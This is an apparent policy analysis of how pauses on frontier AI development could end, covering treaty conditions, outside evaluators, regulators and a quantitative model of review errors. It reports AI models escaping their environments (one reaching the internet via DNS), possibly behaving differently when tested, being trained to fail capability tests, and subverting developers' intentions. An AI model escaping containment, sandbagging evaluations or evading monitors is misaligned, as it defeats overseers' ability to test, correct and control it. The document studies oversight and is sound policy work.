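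| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke thinks the parties would care most about accuracy, then sovereignty, then verifiability, and least about precedent. Progress in preparedness ranks best by that order, but its high score for accuracy applies only to an ideal version. Finke considers how to determine whether preparedness has improved enough an open problem, and an inaccurate measure would lose most of the advantage.

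He considers having a council of experts estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, and recommend ending the treaty if the limits no longer made much difference. Governments might reject the recommendation because they worry more about unemployment than the council does, or are more willing to take risks. The council could instead publish a list of technical problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and wait for solutions. Solutions would be easier to verify, but the experts would have to know today which ones would make AI safe.

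The rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke cites a count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of which involved malicious actors, so a requirement of none would keep the limits in place indefinitely. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose. Finke also points out that a period without incidents under the limits would not show that AI would stay safe without them.

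### Leaving the condition until later

Finke proposes agreeing on the limits now and on the end condition later. His treaty would last five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end of the fifth year, the treaty ends unless they agree to extend it for two years.

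A country could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members could respond before the newcomer finished its own. Such clauses have caused trouble before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

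Finke's model for deferral is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer two years before they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster, he would put the restrictions first and do the research while they apply. He also expects the parties to learn how the restrictions affect safety research, which would help them write a better condition.

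Limited knowledge is a strong reason to wait before setting a condition. A condition written in 2024 might well have relied on chain-of-thought monitoring or on a complete list of a model's features, and both now look much less promising. A treaty that fixed such a condition for years would either end on poor evidence or never end.

Politically, though, waiting makes agreement harder. At the start, nobody knows which country or company will be ahead in five years, so everyone has some reason to want a fair rule. By then they will know, and each will favour a condition that it has already met and its rivals have not. Finke hopes that views will converge as the dangers become clearer. That may happen, but interests could diverge at the same time.

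This problem is worse because the treaty expires unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, so the least cautious party would have the most bargaining power. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to loosen them, the most cautious party would have the most power, and the limits might never loosen. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

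A fixed cap on computing power would also loosen in practice over five years. If efficiency tripled every year, the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, a training run at the cap in the end would match one with 3⁵, or 243, times as much computing power at the start. Progress would probably be slower under the treaty, but the cap would still loosen long before anyone had met a condition. The parties would have to lower it regularly or add a limit on the models themselves, for which perplexity might be useful.

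So deferral mostly postpones the problem, though it can give the parties time to solve it. Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale by postponing its training run to January without saying what would satisfy it then. A deferred condition would be much more useful if the parties also agreed on a fallback at the start. The fallback could be the best test available now, such as a set detection rate for planted sabotage together with a public challenge that nobody wins for three months, and it would apply unless all the parties accepted something better. It would be crude, but no government could end the limits or keep them forever merely by refusing to agree, so both sides would have a reason to negotiate an improvement.

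Finke also asks companies to turn their existing release rules into conditions that a treaty could use. Most of these rules set necessary conditions for release, such as adequate filters, but not sufficient ones. If a company published a sufficient condition for its own next deployment, governments would have a draft to criticise, and outsiders could see within months whether it worked.

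## Who judges that the condition has been met

Even when the end condition is clear, somebody has to decide whether a developer has met it. That judge has to see the evidence, understand it and be free to rule against the developer. Developers judged nearly all of their own pauses in 2026. By the end of the year, though, Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators, and Amodei was asking Congress for a regulator that could overrule companies, including his own.

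### What each condition requires

A set date requires the least judgement. A legislature, regulator or company sets it, and inspectors look for anyone who releases a model early or secretly keeps training. Nobody has to assess the model unless someone wants an exemption or an extension.

To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, testers need the model itself, the best tools for it, and a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. They also need test questions the developer has never seen, since the developer could train the model to fail familiar ones. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is one example of how much access this could involve. It would require developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details on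 request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

To judge whether an interpretability milestone has been met, researchers need the model's weights so that they can record and edit its activations. They also need the training records to check whether the developer trained the model to pass the audit. Outsiders should run the planted-flaw trials, but many of the people who can interpret the results are employed by the developers. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

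| Condition | Evidence | Access the judge needs | Suitable judge | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The date has passed and the developer really stopped | Release records; for a training pause, records of chip use | A rule-maker sets the date and inspectors enforce it | Stockpile chips and methods; describe a release as a trial |
| Capability threshold | Many failed attempts by skilled testers, or safeguards that match the ability | The full model, a version without refusals, and secret test sets | Testers whom the developer did not choose | Submit a weaker version; train the model to fail the tests |
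| Interpretability milestone | Detection and false-alarm rates on planted flaws, then a clean audit of the withheld model | Weights, earlier saved versions and training records | Outside researchers, with a separate team planting the flaws | Choose easy flaws; train against the audit tools |
| Safety case | An argument, the data behind it and the results of attacks on it | The records behind each claim, and staff who can answer questions | A regulator advised by paid critics | Leave out weak assumptions; stop the attacks early |

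### The developer

A developer knows its own models best, can decide within hours and doesn't have to show its secrets to anyone. But it loses money for as long as the pause lasts, and even an honest company may overlook its own mistakes. In September, OpenAI's model reached the internet through the system that turns domain names into network addresses. The company already had a detector for unusual traffic through that system, but Zinner reports that OpenAI had set it up to exclude the environment where this happened. An outsider who asked which environments each detector covered might have noticed the gap before the restart in August.

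Defenders of self-judgement can point to liability, because a company that carelessly releases a dangerous model may have to pay for the damage. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even if they comply with new safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough, because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more.

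Developers could also judge one another. They have the expertise and a reason to look for flaws in a rival's model, but they might also object to flaws that don't matter, since each week of delay helps their own products. American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a committee of AI companies that votes on when each member may release a model could look a lot like a cartel. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

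A company can largely avoid this obstacle by publishing its own end condition and asking an outsider to check it, since neither step requires an agreement with a rival. Companies that share testing methods probably run less legal risk than companies that agree on release dates. Congress could grant an exemption for anything closer to a joint veto.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company have a permanent team of these evaluators. They would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process.

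Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed.

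Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will receive more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions.

The ban on seeing the architecture could matter more than it appears. For example, an evaluator who did not know that a model had a looped architecture like Astra's might trust its written reasoning too much.

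METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had. It is an achievement that an outside judge examined private evidence and publicly disagreed with the developer, but METR could not force any action in response.

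The public had to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had explained why this is a problem. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can hire friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. If they publish their evidence, independent scientists can judge the evaluators, and other companies can copy what works. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is also reasonable. A second evaluator could ease this conflict by examining the redacted evidence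 and publishing whether it agrees with the first.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
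- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are more specific than anything OpenAI waited for in its summer pauses, and an end condition could include most of them unchanged.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the models a deployment pause holds back. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to study model internals during training, but they will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

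Mowshowitz welcomes all this but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. The assessors are there for a short time, cannot read the company's internal chat and may speak only to some of the staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants.

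The main weakness of these arrangements is that the company chooses its evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires independence and says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that exists to study frontier models depends on the companies for access. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader replied that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

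Letting a company choose its evaluators can make a mistaken clearance more likely even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each evaluator has an independent 20 percent chance of clearing it by mistake. A company that consults five evaluators and publishes the most favourable report has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of obtaining at least one clearance. If a regulator assigned one evaluator, the chance would be 20 percent. Requiring companies to publish every report they commission would also help.

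Another problem is the shortage of people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He is right about a full audit, but judging whether an end condition has been met is a narrower job. In a few weeks, six people could supervise a planted-flaw trial or check that a company has isolated its training systems.

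Cotra's deeper concern is that more staff would not be enough. She writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. She wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for new evidence. So for now, an embedded evaluator could certify that a company has repaired its network but offer only an informed opinion on whether a model is aligned.

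### A government agency

A government can stop a company from ending a pause too early, while an evaluator can only report that it has done so. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other risks worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compared this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder.

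Amodei's November proposal also covers training and use inside the company. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing. He wants a law because a single company that abandons its voluntary commitments can endanger the public.

Critics of this idea can point to Claude Fable 5, which officials suspended within days, never explaining what technical change had satisfied them. An agency with a permanent power to block models could use it against companies the president dislikes. It could also become too cautious if its officials fear blame, since the public will rarely notice the benefits of a model the agency never approved. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example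 to concentrate power in a few companies.

These dangers are a good reason to define the agency's powers carefully. The law could require the agency to publish its standard in advance, give written reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decision in court. The June suspension met none of these requirements. An agency with a published standard would probably act less arbitrarily than one that has to improvise.

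A lack of expertise is harder to fix by law. Companies pay far more than governments, and their newest models change every few months. Licensed testers would help, provided the agency assigns them. Fist, Khan and colleagues list the government's capacity to understand automated AI research as one of seven areas that need work now, before anyone decides whether to slow AI down.

### The powers that exist now

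The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also lets the Commission accept a provider's promise to reduce a serious risk, make that promise binding and close the matter, which is close to a legal procedure for ending a hold on release.

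It is much less clear whether these powers cover unreleased models. In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the EU could act after an escape but could not require a company to keep a model out of internal use beforehand.

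The Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the company's proposal as going further than both, because it would also require regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. Neither state has set up an agency that decides when a pause may end.

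The companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements with the four assessors as meeting the accord, which suggests that a company can comply with a few short projects.

The midterm elections in November made a binding law more likely, but not yet probable. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. About 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass, such as a law that companies must secure their weights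 against theft before they train more powerful models. Such a law would be the first to include an end condition, and inspectors could check whether companies had met it.

### Scientists, the public and an international body

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They wanted development to stay prohibited until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

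The signatories did not name anyone to declare that a consensus exists. The choice of experts could decide the outcome. A group limited to researchers with experience of frontier models would include many who work for the companies, while a group that included all computer scientists would consist mostly of people who have never studied the problem. The voting rule also matters. On a panel of 20, any three members could keep the prohibition in place if lifting it required 90 percent agreement, but any 11 could lift it by a simple majority.

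The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change offers one model for assessing expert opinion. Scientists review the published research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. That process takes years, which would be too slow for a pause of a few months but could suit an indefinite prohibition. Today an honest panel would surely report that no consensus exists, and critics can fairly say that the prohibition might therefore never end. The signatories would accept that risk, since they think nobody should build superintelligence while experts disagree about whether people can control it.

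Public buy-in is easier to measure, though still difficult. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly. The answers depend on how the questions are worded, and Americans cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Still, it makes sense to ask the public how much risk is worth taking, as it does to ask engineers whether a monitor works.

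Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would still require somebody to decide which models it covers, though not when to end it.

An international body's member states would also appoint experts who share their interests, and the states might hide their best methods from the body. It could avoid some of this by reporting only facts. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way to some extent. Its inspectors report what they find at nuclear sites, and governments decide what to do about it. An AI inspectorate could count chips and run planted-flaw trials under agreed rules, then let the member states decide whether to loosen a limit. The states could still deadlock, but they would be working from the same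 results.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 13 March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators traced both crashes to software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The FAA did not set a date for the aircraft's return.

The grounding ended in the United States after 20 months, on 18 November 2020, when the FAA issued an airworthiness directive listing the required changes. Airlines had to install new software that compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem and cannot overpower the pilots. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight with every aircraft before it carried passengers. Pilots needed new training, including simulator sessions. The FAA had published a draft in August and invited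 comments, so outsiders could criticise these conditions before they took effect.

The FAA waited for a standard to be met, and could apply it because investigators already understood the cause of the crashes. Aviation also has a long-established target for faults that could destroy an aircraft, usually taken as less than one per billion flight hours, and AI has no comparable figure.

The case also shows why it matters who judges. Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees approve much of the design on its behalf. The House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that this had created conflicts of interest. For the return to service, the FAA took back the job of inspecting and certifying each new MAX. European regulators did their own review and approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until 2023. Having several independent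 regulators made it harder for a single captured one to decide for everybody.

The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Engineers could trace the crashes to one system and replace it, while OpenAI could not identify a part of its model that caused the September escape, and started a new training run instead. An aircraft also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which may not be true of a model. A parked aircraft is harmless, but a company may still be using an unreleased model internally.

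Even in aviation, successfully fixing one fault provides little evidence about others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a manufacturing error unrelated to MCAS.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can study them. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause on new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop them voluntarily.

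During the pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits, and an advisory board on biosecurity published recommendations in May 2016. White House guidance in January 2017 then allowed an agency to lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable process for reviewing proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services published its framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

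This pause ended once a review procedure was in place, though nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. Before any risky proposal could be funded, reviewers had to ask whether its benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. That approach is attractive for AI because it doesn't require a general theory of safety.

But how well a procedure works depends on the standards its reviewers apply, and a pause that ends with a weak procedure may have to start again. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework did not make clear which research had to go to review. If researchers and funding officials read the rules narrowly, a dangerous experiment might never reach the reviewers. In May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research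 until officials had written a new policy.

The government also paid for much of the research, so it could stop that work by withholding money, though privately funded experiments could continue. AI companies raise their own money, so the government would need a law to stop them. Biologists under review also lose far less from a delay than a company racing to sell its next model.

### The burden of proof

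Boeing had to show the FAA that its changes worked, and virologists had to justify a risky experiment before they received funding for it. In both cases the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to go ahead. Zinner reports that the commentator Ezra Klein has argued that companies should likewise have to show that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it.

A practical reason to agree is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe enough gives it a reason to open its records, whereas requiring a regulator to prove that the model is dangerous gives the developer a reason to withhold them.

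Officials might demand proof of safety that nobody could give. To avoid this, the strength of the proof they require should depend on how much harm could result. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and D the harm from delaying it if it is not. Release is better when pH < (1 − p)D, or equivalently when p < D/(D + H). If H is 20 times D, the developer has to bring p below about 4.8 percent. If H is 10,000 times D, p has to be below about 0.01 percent. An audit that finds no problems but leaves a 3 percent chance that the model is dangerous would be enough in the first case but nowhere near enough in the second.

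Evaluators can estimate p, but only roughly at present. How to weigh a possible catastrophe against a delayed medicine or a lost sale is a question of values, and neither a company nor its evaluators have any special authority to answer it. A government that voters can remove should make that part of the decision. It could set a limit on acceptable risk for each kind of use before the company finishes a model, then let evaluators the company did not choose decide whether it has met that limit.

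## How the conditions compare when safety progress is uncertain

Nobody can predict how long it will take to make a dangerous model safe enough to use. If a pause ends on a set date, people know how long they will wait but not how dangerous the model will be then. If it ends at a safety milestone, they know what standard the model has to meet, but the wait might last six months or ten years.

Governments face a similar choice over pollution. A tax fixes the price of emitting a tonne but leaves total emissions uncertain, while a cap fixes total emissions but leaves the cost uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in 1974, and Gan draws the same comparison in his model of AI development.

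### Promising both safety and speed

Gan asks whether a government could make two promises at once. One is a risk ceiling, which limits the chance of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline, which prevents any stage of AI development from being delayed by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival country take the lead. Whether the government can keep both depends on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured.

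In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The monthly rate of catastrophe is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^−S,

where h is the state hazard of having the current model in the world, k is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the danger. Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI.

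Gan takes his main assumptions from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. The 12 months of permitted delay give the company 30 months in total. The ceiling is a combined rate of 0.049 a month for three leading companies, or a chance of about 4.8 percent each month.

Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model would be about 57 times too dangerous for this ceiling. Reducing the danger that much takes about 5.8 halvings. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and the company spends all its computing power on it, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17.2. That fits within 30 months. But if research is less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2/30), no plan can keep both promises. (The two 57s are a coincidence.)

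The company also has to develop its models in those 30 months. Gan proposes spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule a year late. By then the company has four times the computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. Between 0.57 and 0.69, he does not know whether any plan would work.

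At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes at the end. If the government can be confident that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, it can use a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research, under which customers lose 4.1 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works could therefore save a lot of money, even before the research is finished.

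This model mainly describes a training pause, since the company stops improving its AI systems while it learns. A developer that holds back a finished system faces the same uncertainty about how long the safety work will take.

### Six rules for slowing down

Gan also compares six rules a government could impose. He sets each one to delay some stage of development by about 12 months, except the safety floor, which causes no delay. The last two columns show how many percentage points each rule adds to or takes off the 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

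| Rule | What the company must do | If research is as productive as assumed | If it is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | Down 58.6 | Down 15.3 |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and use the freed computing power for safety | Down 54.8 | Down 20.8 |
| Pause for customers only | Stop all research and use all computing power to serve customers | Down 12.3 | Down 6.4 |
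| Lag on research models | Use only an older model to help with research | Down 6.8 | Up 12.1 |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research | Down 29.1 | Down 7.4 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly danger would exceed the limit | Down 10.5 | Up 24.5 |

The two pauses cause the same delay, but the one in which computing power goes to safety research reduces the danger more than four times as much.

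Of the six conditions, the risk ceiling is the closest to a safety milestone, but it leaves a surprisingly high 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The company runs at full speed for about 13 months, until it reaches the ceiling, and then stays just below it with models that are already dangerous. The plan that starts with a year of safety research has the same ceiling and deadline, and with equally productive research it leaves a 2 percent chance.

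The difference is possible because a monthly limit does not limit the total risk. A company that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on the total risk would be a better standard, though Gan notes that it would conflict with the deadline in the same way.

When safety research is weak, the company has to spend longer at each stage, and the extra months of danger add up. If safety research achieved nothing, the compute floors would also raise the chance of catastrophe, by about 5 percentage points, and the lag would raise it by about 17.

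The ceiling's bad result depends partly on how Gan sets up the comparison. When he makes research less productive in the table, he also adjusts how dangerous the models are, so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. Without this adjustment, halving productivity raises the risk at full speed to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. With the adjustment, the same ceiling raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points. The company misses its deadline by a long way in both versions, so the model is stronger evidence that the ceiling causes delay than that it raises risk.

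### What would overturn these results

The plan to learn first relies on knowledge from early safety research still being useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, the plan would fail under Gan's central assumption about research productivity, because research would need to be 1.07 times as productive. This is a realistic worry because interpretability methods that work on one model may not work on the next.

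It might also be better to pause later, when stronger models can help with the research. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause devoted largely to safety. If early knowledge lasts, an immediate pause is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent. If half of that knowledge fades and research also becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance instead of 30. That gain is small, and a government would have to judge the right moment to get it.

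Many people will think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for AI catastrophe. With a lower figure, his thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. At 5 percent, the ceiling would be about 0.0018 a month. If a government kept the original ceiling instead, it would be much easier to meet.

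Customers would lose far more under the plan if progress were slower. If the dangerous period lasted 36 months at full speed, they would lose 43 percent of five years' services, although the plan would work even if research were slightly less productive.

The biggest weakness is that assessors would have to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to do. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the government does. His model is most useful for showing which facts a government would need before it promised both safety and speed.

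### An invented example

A simpler example shows the choice between a date and a milestone. Suppose a developer holds back a finished model while its staff do necessary safety work. The work has a 30 percent chance of taking 6 months, a 40 percent chance of taking 18 months and a 30 percent chance of taking 60 months.

A 12-month pause ends too early in the 18-month and 60-month cases, which together have a 70 percent probability. A pause that ends at a milestone never ends too early if reviewers always judge the milestone correctly, but it lasts 27 months on average (0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.3 × 60). Two-thirds of that average comes from the 60-month case.

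Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they review the model every three months and always pass it once the work is done, but each review before then has an independent 5 percent chance of passing it by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken pass in n such reviews is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Time the work takes | Chance | Reviews before the model is ready | Chance of a mistaken pass | Contribution to the total |
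|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 1 | 5.0% | 1.50% |
| 18 months | 40% | 5 | 22.6% | 9.05% |
| 60 months | 30% | 19 | 62.3% | 18.68% |

The pause ends too early in about 29 percent of cases, nearly six times the error rate of a single review. Most of these early endings come from the 60-month case, where the model is furthest from ready and reviewers have the most chances to be wrong.

If the pause also lapses after 24 months, it always ends too early in the 60-month case, and the total rises to 1.50 + 9.05 + 30 = 40.55, or about 41 percent. The developer and its customers know the longest they could have to wait, but only because the model goes into use whether or not it is ready.

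### How to ask the question fewer times

A 5 percent error rate is optimistic for a judgement about hidden flaws. If the audit missed a quarter of them, quarterly reviews would end the pause too early about 68 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the 12-month date would.

More frequent reviews also make it more likely that the pause ends too early. If the developer could ask for a review every month, each with a 5 percent error rate, this would happen in about 59 percent of cases. Developers should therefore not be free to keep applying until they get approval.

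One solution is to review the model once a year, which cuts the chance of ending the pause too early to about 8 percent. Another is to keep the quarterly reviews but require two passes in a row, which cuts it to about 2 percent. Either way the average wait is about 29 months.

| How the pause ends | Ends too early | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 70% | 12 months |
| After 18 months | 30% | 18 months |
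| Perfect milestone | 0% | 27 months |
| Quarterly reviews with 5% errors | 29% | 20 months |
| The same, lapsing after 24 months | 41% | 14 months |
| Yearly reviews with 5% errors | 8% | 29 months |
| Two quarterly passes in a row | 2% | 29 months |

All of this assumes that reviews make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if the reviewers always use the same tests. In the extreme case where 5 percent of unready models pass every review and the rest never do, the pause ends too early only 5 percent of the time, however many reviews there are. But a second pass would then add no information. Requiring two passes helps most when the second team uses different methods.

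Developers also change the model between reviews and learn what the reviewers look for. An unready model might therefore have a better chance of passing its tenth review than its first, and the true figure could be higher than 29 percent.

In the table, an 18-month date looks about as good as quarterly reviews only because whoever chose it knew how long the work might take. If the middle case took 19 months instead of 18, the 18-month date would end the pause too early 70 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for quarterly reviews. The reviews would do better because reviewers can respond when the work runs late, even if they make mistakes.

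### When a rival catches up

Suppose the developer and its customers lose one unit of value for each month of waiting, counting lost sales and the benefits people go without. In month 12, a rival releases an equally capable model, and the loss rises to three units a month because customers switch.

Under the perfect milestone, the average cost of the whole pause rises from 27 units to about 61. The pause lasts an average of 16.8 months beyond month 12 (0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 48), and each of those months costs two extra units.

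The rival's release doesn't finish any of the safety work, so the developer's model still has a 70 percent chance of being unready in month 12. If it is unready, the remaining wait averages 24 months. Waiting that long would mean a loss of 24 units without the rival and 72 with it, so the developer should release an unready model only if it expects the harm from release to be smaller than the loss from waiting.

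A rival can therefore be a good reason to accept more risk, but it is never evidence that the risk has fallen. The extra cost also depends on whose losses count. Much of it is the developer's lost revenue, some of which goes to the rival, so a government acting for the public should count less of it than the company would. A release may also add less harm if the rival's model already does the same damage, which is the argument behind some companies' competitor clauses.

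### Whether a pause might never end

The perfect milestone looks much worse if the safety work might never be finished. Even a small chance of that makes the average wait infinite, and people have to decide how bad a permanent stop would be.

Permanently withholding a single model would not be very bad. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, and its customers had a successor within two months. The dispute is about a halt across the whole industry, which, if permanent, could deprive people of cures and wealth that advanced AI might have brought.

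Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, thinks a permanent stop is unlikely, and there are good reasons to agree. Companies would press every month to resume, and each country in an agreement would be tempted to leave it. Cheaper chips and better methods would also make the limits harder to enforce. Even a five-year industry-wide pause would be a remarkable political achievement.

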